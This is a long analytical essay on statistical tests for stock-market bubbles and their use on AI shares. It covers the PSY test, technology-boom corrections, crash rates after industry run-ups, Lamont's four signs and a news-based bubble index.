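The Nasdaq Composite stood at about 930 when the alarm started at the end of June 1995. It peaked at 5,049 in March 2000 and bottomed at 1,114 in October 2002. An investor who sold when the alarm started would have missed a more than fivefold rise and could never have bought back at a lower price. When the alarm stopped at the end of September 2000, the index had fallen about 27% from its peak. It then fell a further 70% from that level, so the end of the alarm was a more useful signal to sell than its start.

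### The PSY test, step by step

The 2011 test starts every window at the same date, which causes trouble when the data contain more than one bubble. An early boom and bust makes the series look as if it returns to a stable level, and this can hide a later bubble. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, therefore vary the start date as well. On any given day, the analyst does the following:

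1. Set the minimum window, which is the shortest stretch of data that a regression may use. The usual rule is a fraction $0.01 + 1.8/\sqrt{T}$ of a sample with $T$ observations. This gives 40 months out of 400, or 67 days out of 1,000.
2. Run the regression on a window of that length ending today.
3. Move the start of the window back by one observation, keep the end at today, and run the regression again. Repeat until the window reaches the first observation.
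4. Keep the largest ADF statistic from all these windows.
5. Simulate many random walks of the same length and put each through steps 2 to 4. The critical value is the level that only 5% of them exceed.
6. Start an alarm on the first day that the largest statistic exceeds the critical value. Stop it on the first later day that the statistic falls below. A further rule ignores alarms that last only a few observations.

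If $w$ is the minimum window, step 4 gives

$$\text{BSADF}_t = \max_{1 \le s \le t-w+1} \text{ADF}_{s,t}$$

where $\text{ADF}_{s,t}$ is the statistic for the window from date $s$ to date $t$, and BSADF stands for "backward supremum ADF". With 1,000 days of prices, the last day alone takes 934 regressions. The largest of 934 statistics will tend to be high even if the price is a random walk, so the simulated critical value has to allow for the search.

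A very short minimum window gives erratic estimates, while a long one can dilute a new bubble with the quiet period before it.

The 5% in step 5 applies to each date separately, so someone who runs the test every month for many years is likely to get a false alarm, even if prices follow a pure random walk. Phillips and Shi later proposed simulating critical values in a way that controls the false alarm rate over a longer period, such as a year or two.

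### US share prices from 1871 to 2010

Phillips, Shi and Yu ran the test on the monthly price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500 and its predecessors from January 1871 to December 2010. The table shows the four main alarms after 1920, with the market's peak and its drawdown, the percentage fall from that peak to the following low.

| Alarm started | Last month of alarm | Market peak | Months from alarm to peak | Drawdown |
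|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1928 | October 1929 | September 1929 | 10 | 86% |
| January 1955 | April 1956 | August 1956 | 19 | 22% |
| June 1986 | September 1987 | August 1987 | 14 | 34% |
| November 1995 | August 2001 | March 2000 | 52 | 49% |

All four alarms came before the peak, which is good evidence that the test can detect a boom in progress. It is weaker evidence that the shares were overpriced, because after the alarms of 1955 and 1995 the S&P 500 never fell back to its level when each alarm began.

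The test also flagged some periods when prices were collapsing, such as October 2008 to April 2009. In a steep fall, as in a bubble, the price can move away from its starting level at a growing speed, which can make $\beta$ positive. An analyst has to check whether the price was rising or falling to tell a bubble from a collapse.

The 2011 test found far fewer episodes in the same data. It found the dot-com boom, but its alarm started in July 1997, 20 months after the PSY alarm.

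Nobody knows when these bubbles began, so we can't tell how long each had been growing before its alarm. Researchers can measure that delay only in simulations, where they choose the starting date.

### Why the test gives no termination window

A PSY alarm stops after the explosive growth has stopped. After the market peaked in 2000, the alarm took 17 months to stop. The regression contains no critical time or hazard rate, so even a correct alarm does not indicate whether the bubble will last another week or another four years. The test therefore addresses H1, that bubbles can be diagnosed in real time, but not H2.

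A termination window based on the lengths of past alarms would have closed three years before the dot-com boom ended. The first three alarms in the table lasted 12, 16 and 16 months, so a forecaster using them in November 1995 would have expected the boom to end by early 1997.

Even for H1, the test detects explosive growth, which can have causes other than a bubble. Chen and colleagues simulated samples in which a new technology had raised fundamental value and there was no bubble, and the test wrongly detected one in 93% to 100% of them.

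### Choices that change the answer

The analyst has to choose between testing raw prices and testing their logarithms. Ordinary growth looks explosive in raw prices, because a share that rises by 10% every year gains more dollars each year. Taking logarithms solves this by turning steady percentage growth into a straight line. But a Blanchard and Watson bubble that already makes up most of the price also grows at a nearly steady percentage rate, so a test on log prices can miss the bubble when it is largest.

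The price-dividend ratio is useful because it compares the price with what the shares pay out, which is close to Engsted's criterion of explosive prices without explosive dividends. Phillips, Wu and Yu made a similar comparison by testing Nasdaq dividends separately, and found no explosive growth in them. However, the ratio also rises when companies buy back shares instead of paying dividends, or when investors accept a lower return, and it is undefined for companies that pay no dividend.

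The estimated dates of a bubble can also depend on the frequency of the data. Monschang and Wilfling (2021), in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*, applied two dating procedures to 45 years of Nasdaq data, and both gave different dates for monthly and daily prices. A coefficient of 1.02 a month is only about 1.0009 a day, so with daily prices the regression has to detect a tiny departure from 1 in much noisier data. In their simulations, the procedure that generally dated bubbles more accurately also frequently reported bubbles that did not exist.

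The start of the sample affects the 2011 test most because every one of its regressions begins there. In the PSY test, a longer history adds windows to each day's search, which raises both the largest statistic and the critical value.

These choices can matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues ran the PSY test on the Nasdaq, it gave a brief alarm in May 1996 and a main one from November 1999 to March 2000. The 2011 test had given a single alarm from June 1995 to September 2000. The main alarm therefore began four months before the peak with the PSY test and 57 months before it with the 2011 test. An investor could have acted on the later alarm, but in 1995 nobody could have known which set-up would be more useful.

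Changing volatility is probably the hardest problem. The basic tests assume that the typical size of a price change stays the same, which is rarely true of shares. If a price drifts calmly for two years and then starts to swing widely, the biggest moves all come at the end of the sample, and if a few of them happen to be upward, the price seems to be accelerating. Monschang and Wilfling also simulated prices with a *leverage effect*, in which volatility rises more after a fall than after a gain. Most of the tests they tried had badly distorted false alarm rates, including several designed to cope with changing volatility. The tests also often missed a realistic type of simulated bubble.

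### A test with separate thresholds for start and collapse

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) adapt the 2011 test to prices with changing volatility. Like the 2011 test, theirs starts every window at the first observation and adds one day at a time. Their preferred statistic is the number of days in the window times the estimate of $\delta - 1$. For example, with 1,000 days and an estimated $\delta$ of 1.002, it equals 2.

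They prove that, in long samples of a random walk, this statistic behaves the same way whether volatility is constant or changes persistently. The proof requires the average variance to settle down early and stay nearly constant afterwards. This allows temporary volatile spells, but not a lasting rise in volatility.

The main practical change is to the thresholds, which Sarkar and Wells get by simulation. For the start of a bubble, they simulated random walks with changing volatility and took the level that 10% of the statistics exceeded, roughly $\log(n)/10$, where $n$ is the number of days and the logarithm is natural. For the collapse, they simulated prices containing a bubble with random dates and strengths, and took the level that 10% of the statistics fell below, approximately $\log(n)/2$. With 1,000 days, an alarm starts when the statistic rises above 0.69 and stops when it falls below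 3.45.

The collapse threshold is higher than the start threshold because the windows still contain the whole bubble after it ends, so the statistic falls slowly. Sarkar and Wells derive a formula for this decline when a very large bubble ends and the price then wanders around its peak. If the bubble ended on day 600, their formula implies that the statistic would fall below the collapse threshold around day 690. If the start threshold were used for both, as in the 2011 approach, the alarm would continue until about day 917.

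The collapse threshold is much less reliable than the start threshold. For samples of 900 and 1,000 days, the simulations gave 4.6 and 4.1, reasonably near the formula's 3.4 and 3.5. For 500 days, or about two years of trading, they gave −0.3 where the formula gives 3.1, so using the formula could signal a collapse much too early. A statistic of 2 is also above the start threshold but below the formula's collapse threshold, so the alarm for a mild bubble may end almost as soon as it begins.

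In simulations, the new test found more bubbles than the 2011 test. When the bubble ran from 20% to 50% of the way through the sample, the new test identified its start in 97.6% of runs and the 2011 test in 94.9%. When the bubble ran from 50% to 65%, the figures were 63.6% and 53.2%. The new test's advantage was about 8 percentage points when volatility was constant and only about 5 when it changed, so most of the gain seems to come from the new thresholds rather than from better handling of volatility.

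Sarkar and Wells do not report how often the new test raised a false alarm in simulations without a bubble. They rely on a proof that false alarms vanish as the sample grows. For a sample of 1,000 days, their simulated 10% level was 0.84, so the 0.69 threshold is somewhat looser than they intended.

The estimated dates are accurate for strong bubbles. In one set of simulations, the true bubble ran from 20% to 50% of the sample, and the average estimates were 20.4% and 51.0%. For a weaker bubble that ran from 50% to 65%, the average estimates were 40% and 44%. Both fall before the bubble began, which suggests that many of the detections were false alarms.

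Sarkar and Wells date the start of explosive prices in the 1990s Nasdaq to early April 1995, two months earlier than the 2011 test does. Both tests date the collapse to September 2000. Sarkar and Wells count the earlier start as a gain, but nobody knows the true starting date, and a warning almost five years before the peak is not obviously better for coming two months sooner.

The alarm may not even have come sooner. For daily data, they count a start only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two consecutive months, and a collapse only if it stays below for one month, and they date each to the first day of that period. If they applied this rule to the Nasdaq, an investor in 1995 would have had to wait until June for confirmation, the same month as the 2011 test's alarm.

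Sarkar and Wells also describe their data as adjusted prices and do not mention taking logarithms. If they used prices in dollars, ordinary growth would push the estimates towards an alarm. The assumption about variance would also be hard to defend, because a stock's typical daily move in dollars grows with its price even if its percentage volatility doesn't change. Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, which would make its typical daily move in dollars about eight times as large.

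Finally, the method allows for only one bubble per price series. An analyst who suspects more than one has to split the history, and the split can affect the result. Sarkar and Wells date bubbles in most of their shares from 2022 onwards, but they use 2018 to 2022 for Tesla and start in July 2018 for the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. These choices are reasonable for describing the past, but an analyst running the test in real time would have to choose the starting date before knowing where the bubbles were.

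## Separating a technology boom from a bubble

An explosive price is evidence of a bubble only if fundamental value could not have grown the same way. But a *general-purpose technology*, one that many industries can use, such as electricity or the internet, can make fundamental value grow explosively for a time. AI may be such a technology, so anyone testing AI shares for explosive prices has to consider how much of the price growth it could explain.

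### Why hoped-for profits grow like a bubble

If investors require a return of 8% a year, the present value of a payout ten years away grows by 8% a year until the company pays it. The bubble term in the present-value formula also grows at 8%, so until a new technology starts to pay, the value of its future profits grows at the same rate as a bubble.

The match holds even if the technology might fail. Suppose a technology has a chance $\pi$ of still looking promising a year from now, and its expected profits otherwise vanish. In every year that the technology survives, the value of those profits has to grow by a factor of $(1+R)/\pi$, the same factor as for a Blanchard and Watson bubble with the same chance of surviving.

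For example, suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its payouts normally grow by 4% a year, and investors require an 8% return. Without the new technology, the share would be worth $25. Starting in year 11, the technology could raise payout growth in steps to 8%, 12%, 16% and then 20% a year, after which growth would fall back to 4% in the same steps. In each of the first ten years, the technology has a 20% chance of proving useless. The value of the possible gains therefore rises by 35% (1.08 divided by 0.8) in each of those years that the technology survives.

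| Year | Ordinary business | Hoped-for gains | Share price | Price growth that year | Payout growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $27.0 | $2.4 | $29.4 | 6.0% | 4% |
| 5 | $30.4 | $5.8 | $36.2 | 8.0% | 4% |
| 8 | $34.2 | $14.3 | $48.5 | 11.6% | 4% |
| 10 | $37.0 | $26.1 | $63.1 | 14.9% | 4% |
| 14 | $43.3 | $34.0 | $77.3 | 4.8% | 20% |

For ten years, the price rises faster and faster while payouts grow at a steady 4%. This share would look like a bubble under the dividend check that Phillips, Wu and Yu ran on the Nasdaq, although it is not one. The price boom ends just before the payout boom begins, because by year 10 investors know that the technology works. If the technology had failed in year 10, the price would have dropped by a third, from about $55 to $37, even though every buyer had paid a fair price.

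### How often the PSY test is fooled

Chen and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the technology cannot fail and investors know its whole path in advance. They use a standard approximation of the present-value formula in logarithms:

$$p_t - d_t = C + \mathcal{T}_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \rho^j\,\delta_{t+1+j}$$

Here $p_t$ is the log of fundamental value, $d_t$ the log of the latest payout, $C$ a constant, and $\delta$ the extra payout growth the technology brings each period. The discount factor $\rho$ is a little below 1. The technology term $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the discounted sum of all the extra growth still to come. Until the extra growth starts, $\mathcal{T}_t$ grows by a factor of $1/\rho$ per period, the same rate as a bubble term in this model. Once most of the extra growth has happened, $\mathcal{T}_t$ shrinks. The price-dividend ratio therefore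 rises and falls as if a bubble had formed and burst, while payouts stay permanently higher.

They then simulated 200 samples of 300 periods each that included a technology but no bubble. The technology's extra payout growth climbed to 15 percentage points over 30 periods and faded over the next 90. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the PSY test falsely detected a bubble in 93% of samples when run on log prices with a straight-line trend removed, and in 100% when run on the price-dividend ratio. Without the technology, the rates were 4.5% and 2%. Results were similar for three other hump-shaped paths of extra payout growth.

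The 93% figure depends on a technology whose extra growth peaks at 15 points over 120 periods, which makes payouts about 8,000 times higher than they would otherwise have been. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the Magnificent Seven, whose earnings grew by 30% to 50% in 2023 and 2024, but that was over only two years. For the late 1990s, they put the extra growth at about 7 points. With peaks of 6 and 8 points, the false alarm rates were 20.5% and 34% for log prices, and 29.5% and 64% for the price-dividend ratio, which is still four to thirteen times the nominal rate.

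The approximation also exaggerates the effect, because it is accurate only while the price-dividend ratio stays near its usual level. In the 15-point case, it makes the price grow by about 14% a period at the height of the boom, though investors require only 6%. Under the exact formula, the price cannot grow faster than the required return if investors foresee its path, because they would bid it up immediately.

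Real investors, however, learn about a technology gradually, and good news can push the price up much faster. Chen and colleagues added this uncertainty to a milder case, with a peak of 4 points. When investors were very unsure how large the gains would be, the false alarm rate for the price-dividend ratio rose from 10.4% to 29%. For log prices, the rate barely changed unless uncertainty was extreme. The simulations show that a technology boom can trigger a false alarm, but the 93% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real markets.

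### Taking the technology out of the price

Chen and colleagues propose a correction, which has four steps:

1. Choose a training period that probably contained no bubble. They use 1975 to 1990 for the dot-com boom and 2006 to 2019 for the AI boom.
2. Over that period, estimate how the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, moved with three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), the number of patents granted, and total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produced it.
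3. Apply the estimated relationship to later values of the three measures. This gives the price that the technology would justify.
4. Subtract that price from the actual one, in logs, and run the PSY test on the gap.

For the dot-com boom, the correction removed the brief alarm of May 1996 and left one from December 1999 to March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked. The technology measures explained the index well until about 1997, but the index then rose above the level they implied. The remaining signal was weak, with a test statistic of 1.95, just above the 1.92 cutoff for a 10% false alarm rate and below the 2.18 cutoff for a 5% rate.

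For 2020 to 2025, the corrected test found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq. The statistic was −0.28, far below the 10% cutoff of 1.81, and the index was on average about 17% below the level the technology measures would justify. The test still found no explosive growth whichever month from January 2010 to December 2019 the training period ended in. However, one version with nine explanatory variables exceeded the 10% cutoff.

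They also tested the Magnificent Seven separately, using each company's revenue and research spending per share instead of the national measures. A statistic above the cutoff is a positive test result for a bubble.

| Company | Before correction | After correction | 10% cutoff (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.16 | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| Tesla | 2.82 | 4.70 | 1.76 |
| Microsoft | 2.52 | 0.61 | 1.95 |
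| Alphabet | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.83 |
| Apple | 1.79 | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.46 | −0.05 | 1.74 |
| Amazon | 1.37 | −0.45 | 1.91 |

Nvidia is the most informative case. Its uncorrected price was explosive from January 2024 until the data ended in March 2026, and the growth in its revenue and research spending was enough to account for this. The signals that remain after the correction provide little evidence about AI, because Tesla's date from 2020 and 2021, during the enthusiasm for electric vehicles, and Apple's date from the early to mid-2000s.

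### Problems with the correction

The Nasdaq result doesn't show that technology explains the rise, because the ordinary PSY test, without the correction for technology, also found no bubble in the index between 2020 and 2025. Chen and colleagues also replaced the technology measures with three unrelated ones: consumer sentiment, industrial production and an index of expected market volatility. With each of these, the test still found no bubble in the AI years.

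A more serious problem is that a bubble can raise the technology measures, because high share prices let companies raise money cheaply and spend it on computers and research. If the three measures absorb 60% of a bubble in this way, correcting for them removes that part, and the test can detect only the remaining 40%. Chen and colleagues accept this, and treat a positive result as robust and a negative one as a limit on the explosive growth that the measures have not absorbed. A negative result does not limit the size of the whole bubble unless we know how much the measures absorbed.

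This matters a lot for AI because the boom is largely IT investment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will reach about $765 billion in 2026. In the relationship that Chen and colleagues estimated for 2006 to 2019, doubling IT investment would justify a Nasdaq more than four times as high, if the other measures stayed the same. The correction therefore treats the spending as evidence of value before anyone knows whether it will be profitable.

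According to Wang and Chen, data centers brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion in revenue in one recent quarter. If customers are spending this much because of an AI bubble, that revenue could fall when the bubble ends, and a share price in line with today's revenue would still be too high.

Chen and colleagues looked for this feedback by checking whether share returns helped predict the technology measures. They found no sign of it during the two booms, but they had fewer than 40 months of data for each, too few to rule it out. In the calmer AI-era months, returns did help predict productivity.

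The relationship between technology and prices has also changed over time. A doubling of IT investment went with a 37% higher Nasdaq in the 1975 to 1990 data, compared with more than 300% in the later period. Chen and colleagues tested whether the coefficients were stable and rejected stability in both training periods. This undermines findings of a bubble as well as findings of no bubble, because an outdated relationship can produce an explosive gap between actual and predicted prices without any bubble. Apple may be an example, because its alarms fall outside the training period and the estimated relationship fits its share price poorly.

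The dot-com result is fragile too. The signal disappeared when the training period ended in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, and when either IT investment or patents was left out.

The correction is also hard to use in real time. Statistical agencies publish investment and productivity data late and then revise them. Chen and colleagues also turned quarterly figures into monthly ones by drawing a smooth curve through them, so a month's estimate depends partly on later quarters that an analyst would not have seen. When they used technology data that were three months old, as a real analyst might have to, the dot-com signal fell just below the 10% cutoff, and with six-month-old data it fell well below.

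They illustrate a further delay with a simulation in which a technology boom overlaps with a real bubble. The ordinary test signaled a bubble 41 periods before one began. The corrected test did not signal early, but it detected the bubble only 84 periods into its 100-period run. They chose this single simulation as a clear illustration, and they gave the test the exact technology component, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

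### Why a rational technology boom can end in a crash

In the example at the start of this section, prices crash if the technology fails. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue that prices can also crash when the technology succeeds, because the risk spreads to the whole economy. At first, only a few small companies use the new technology. If it disappoints, the rest of the economy is barely affected, and investors can protect themselves by holding many different shares. Once the whole economy is preparing to adopt it, a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can't diversify this risk away, so they require a higher return, which lowers share prices.

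A small increase in the required return can outweigh good news about profits. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its payouts will grow by 6% a year, and investors require an 8% return. The share is worth $50. If wide adoption of the technology raises expected growth to 6.5% but also raises the required return to 9.5%, the share's value falls by a third, to $33.

In a 2007 draft, Pástor and Veronesi describe such bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". Historians see a run of good news followed by a fall in stock prices because they pick out the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time do not know which technologies will succeed.

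Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute that this mechanism produces crashes. They reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that the share price fell only in a simplified version, where the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one preset date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps. In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt at any time, so risk rises gradually and the price climbs throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported only the ratio of market value to book value for this version. That ratio falls because book value grows faster than the price. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash only with assumptions that they consider implausible.

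They also compare the model with history. If rising risk had caused the dot-com crash, share prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but the profitability of Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their prices. They argue that wide adoption of AI already looks likely, so rising risk should already be pushing prices down, but they found prices and profitability rising together as of March 2026.

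This weakens one explanation of a rational crash, but Gutierrez and Ready point to another in an earlier paper by Pástor and Veronesi, which argued that uncertainty about growth raises prices by itself. Suppose again that a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and that investors require an 8% return. If the dividend is equally likely to grow by 3% or 7% a year forever, the share is worth either $20 or $100, so its fair price is $60. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the average of what they expected, the price falls to about $33, even though they had not been too optimistic about growth.

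### The case for expecting a correction in AI shares

Five economists at the European Central Bank used similar reasoning in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), an August post that gives their own views. They argue that a correction in share prices is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. On the rational view, shares such as Nvidia's are expensive because the possible gains are very large while buyers can lose only what they invested. Prices may then fall as the risk spreads to the whole economy. On the behavioural view, overconfident investors have pushed prices above fundamental value, and prices will fall further when confidence fades.

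They note that US share prices are close to their historical peak relative to average earnings over the past ten years, and cite earlier booms in railways, electricity, radio and the internet. They don't estimate the likelihood, size or timing of a correction, and consider these impossible to know in advance. If AI proves transformative enough, valuations might still be much higher after a correction than they are now.

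The argument that a fall could come even without a bubble is sound, but the claim that one is likely has less support. The rational explanation relies on the mechanism that Gutierrez and Ready dispute, and Andersson and colleagues themselves allow that strong enough profit growth could offset the rise in risk. The historical argument relies on famous booms, and people tend to remember the ones that collapsed. Greenwood and colleagues counted every US industry whose shares had risen fast enough to qualify, and found that just over half crashed within two years.

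Andersson and colleagues worry about the damage from a fall in prices, whatever causes it. Euro area households have about €440 billion invested in US technology shares, mostly through funds, and may not realise how concentrated those funds are. If many people withdraw their money at once, the funds have to sell shares, which pushes prices down further. Andersson and colleagues also think that governments and central banks have less room to limit the damage than they had after the dot-com crash.

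### What a later fall in prices would prove

The fundamental value of AI shares depends on what investors can reasonably expect at the time, so a sharp fall would show only that expectations or required returns had changed. An irrational bubble, a failed technology, a rise in risk or a narrowing of uncertainty could each cause such a fall, so the fall alone would not prove that there had been a bubble.

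Profits give only partial evidence of whether a boom was a bubble. If prices and profits fall together, as they did after March 2000, investors had expected too much, though this doesn't show whether they should have known better. If prices fall while profits keep rising, either a bubble burst or investors began to require a higher return.

The absence of a crash would not rule out a bubble either, because a bubble can deflate slowly while payouts catch up with the price. Better evidence of a bubble would be a price that stayed high for many years after AI had spread through the economy, without the payouts to justify it. A price based on expected profits should eventually be backed by cash, since only a bubble can raise the price without ever producing any. But this evidence would come far too late to identify a bubble in real time.

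A record of many booms is more informative than any single crash. If investors price technology booms fairly, gains on the winners make up for losses on the rest. In the example at the start of this section, only about one technology in nine survives all ten years, yet investors who buy many such shares still earn 8% a year on average. Unusually low average returns after a diagnostic's alarms would suggest that the diagnostic finds overpriced shares. Normal returns would fit either a fairly priced boom or a Blanchard and Watson bubble, whose holders also earn a fair return on average.

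A crash inside a published termination window therefore supports only the forecaster's timing (H2), not the diagnosis of a bubble (H1).

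## Estimating the chance of a crash from past run-ups, share issuance and news

The simplest way to estimate the chance of a crash is to count how often similar price rises in the past ended in one. The forecaster first writes down what counts as a similar rise and what counts as a crash.

### Counting run-ups and crashes

Greenwood and colleagues estimated how often crashes followed run-ups in 48 US industries, using share returns from 1926 to 2014. They defined a *run-up* as a case in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and returned at least 50% over five years. The last condition excludes recoveries from a slump. They found 40 run-ups, dating each from the first month in which the industry met all three conditions, and the same industry could not qualify again for two years. They counted a *crash*, a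 fall of at least 40%, only if it happened within two years after that date. Under this rule, a collapse in 2000 would not count as a success for a forecaster who called a bubble in 1996.

They then varied the size of the two-year rise, and repeated the count for industry sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Two-year rise of at least | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
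|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any month, whatever the rise | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

A US industry whose shares had doubled in this way was almost four times as likely to crash as a US industry in an ordinary month. For foreign sectors the ratio was only about two, because they crashed more often to begin with. These frequencies are a natural benchmark for more complex diagnostics.

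The US crash rates for the largest rises come from very few cases. Even if the cases were independent, 12 crashes in 15 run-ups would be compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 93%, and 21 in 40 with a rate of about 38% to 67%. The real uncertainty is wider because industries often boom together. Four of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. Grouped by date, the 21 crashes came from only about eight market episodes.

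### How crashes can be likelier when average returns are no worse

After a run-up of 100%, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the next two years, which almost exactly cancelled the gains of the other 19. The market also returned about 0% on average over the same periods, so buying every industry after its run-up would have roughly matched the market, even though more than half of them crashed.

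Crashes also tend to start well after an industry qualifies as a run-up, so investors who sold on a correct warning could have missed large gains. The computer hardware industry qualified in March 1999. Its shares rose another 113% over the next 17 months and then fell 68%, leaving them 32% below where they started. Someone who bought when it qualified and sold a year later would have doubled their money. On average, the industries that crashed peaked six months after they qualified, at a price 30% higher.

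A crash is measured as the fall from a later peak, so it can include cases in which investors made money. After December 1979, precious metals shares doubled in nine months and then lost 48%. This counts as a crash, but an investor who held them for the full two years made 9%.

High volatility alone would make both large falls and large gains more likely, so Greenwood and colleagues also counted how many of the US run-ups led to a further boom. They defined this as a return of at least 40% above the interest on Treasury bills over the next two years. Only 18% of the run-ups led to one, compared with 53% that led to a crash. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because a boom has to last until the end of the two years, while a crash can start from any peak along the way. They also compared industries with similar past volatility, which is a more direct check and better evidence. Those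 that had just had a run-up were still much more likely to crash.

The claim that returns are no worse after a run-up holds relative to the market but appears not to hold relative to Treasury bills. Over all months in the data, the average US industry earned 21% more than Treasury bills over two years, but after a 100% run-up it earned 10% less than bills. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 11 points on the second figure, so the 31-point gap is nearly three standard errors. Run-ups in single industries tend to come late in a rising market, and the whole market then does badly. This somewhat weakens the support for Fama, although the gap is also uncertain because there were few separate episodes.

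### What the run-ups that crashed had in common

Greenwood and colleagues then looked for features that an investor could have seen at the time. They compared 11 of them between the run-ups that crashed and those that did not. These were the most informative in the US data:

| Feature when the run-up qualified | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
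| Companies that had issued new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Gain in the second of the two years, as a share of the starting price | 123% | 91% |
| Market's price relative to ten-year average earnings | 25 | 19 |

The volatility rank compares the industry's shares with all other shares at the time. A company counts as an issuer if it has just listed or increased its share count by at least 5%. A run-up was also more likely to end in a crash when shares in the industry's younger companies had risen more than shares in its older ones.

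The paper's abstract lists share turnover, or how often shares change hands, among the features that help forecast a crash. Turnover did not help in the US data, where it was high in all the run-ups and slightly higher in those that did not crash. Sales growth, the feature closest to fundamental value, did not distinguish the two groups either.

The third row of the table measures acceleration, the pattern Zhao and Sornette used in their reply to Fama. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the size of the run-ups. Those that crashed had gained 172% over the two years and the others 141%, so the second year contributed about 71% of the total gain in one group and 64% in the other.

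With 11 features and 40 cases, some features will look useful by chance. To allow for this, Greenwood and colleagues calculate that a feature needs a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 3.01. None of the features in the US comparison reached it, although acceleration came close at 2.99. However, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the two groups were alike on every feature, and a less strict correction left at least five features that predicted returns.

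The foreign data partly confirm the US results. Acceleration and a highly priced market again preceded crashes, with much stronger statistical evidence than in the US, but share issuance was a weaker sign. Crashes were more common in industries with older companies in the US but in those with younger companies abroad, so a forecaster relying on the US age pattern would have misjudged which foreign industries were more likely to crash.

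### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont used his own judgment to weigh similar features when he estimated a 70% chance of an AI bubble. He looks for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are in a bubble, heavy issuance of new shares, and new money flowing in. In January 2026, he told Lichtenberg that there was no AI bubble, because companies were not issuing shares. He regards company executives as the "smart money", since they know their business better than outsiders do and can sell shares when the price is too high.

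By November, he thought all four signs were basically present. US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the 12 months to 12 November, after buying back a net $69 billion in the previous 12 months. He also thought the case for overvaluation had strengthened, because long-term interest rates after inflation had risen by about one percentage point, which lowers the present value of future profits.

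SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion in net issuance because Lamont's method counts a newly listed company's full market value, even though companies usually sell only a small part of their shares when they list. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, while the remaining US companies together bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. Lamont puts total net issuance at 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, it would be roughly 0.25%.

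Lamont agrees that one company issuing shares is not a wave, but he argues that issuance may naturally be concentrated when a handful of companies make up so much of the market. The historical evidence does not settle this because Greenwood and colleagues measured the percentage of companies that issued shares, so SpaceX would count as one company, however large. Their finding about issuance therefore supports Lamont's reading only if many AI companies are issuing shares.

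Companies may issue shares because their executives think the shares are overpriced, or because they need money for data centers. Meta, for example, has announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion in shares to pay for its AI spending. Asked which explanation he favored, Lamont said, "I'm not sure. Could be both." If the money is for data centers, issuance is weak evidence that prices are too high.

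The 70% is one experienced person's judgment. Lamont has not published a formula that turns the four signs into a probability, so nobody can check how often such a reading would have been right in the past. His reasoning is easier to assess because he named the missing sign in January, before it appeared, and changed his mind when it did.

### An index built from The Economist

Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School have studied one of Lamont's signs, what people say about the market, more systematically. They built an index of bubble talk from about 796,000 articles in *The Economist* (Wilkins 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). A large language model picked out about 468,000 articles that substantively discussed financial markets and scored each one on several features, such as the intensity of its speculative narratives.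 Three statistical models then combined the scores, each with different weights.

The researchers checked the index against 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the British railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news report, the index was higher in a bubble month than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, and in 94% for the dot-com bubble. Tossing a coin would give 50%. (Wilkins reports the 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, which seems to be a misreading.)

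A dynamic factor model, which treats the scores as noisy signs of a single hidden quantity that changes over time, gave a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. The same model gave 92% at the dot-com peak in 2000, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik. The other two models gave about 40%, which is also high by historical standards.

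A probability of 97% means odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of a bubble, while 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so the odds differ by a factor of almost 50. All three models use scores from the same kind of article, so the difference comes from how they turn the scores into a probability. Reporting only the 97% hides how much the estimate depends on the model.

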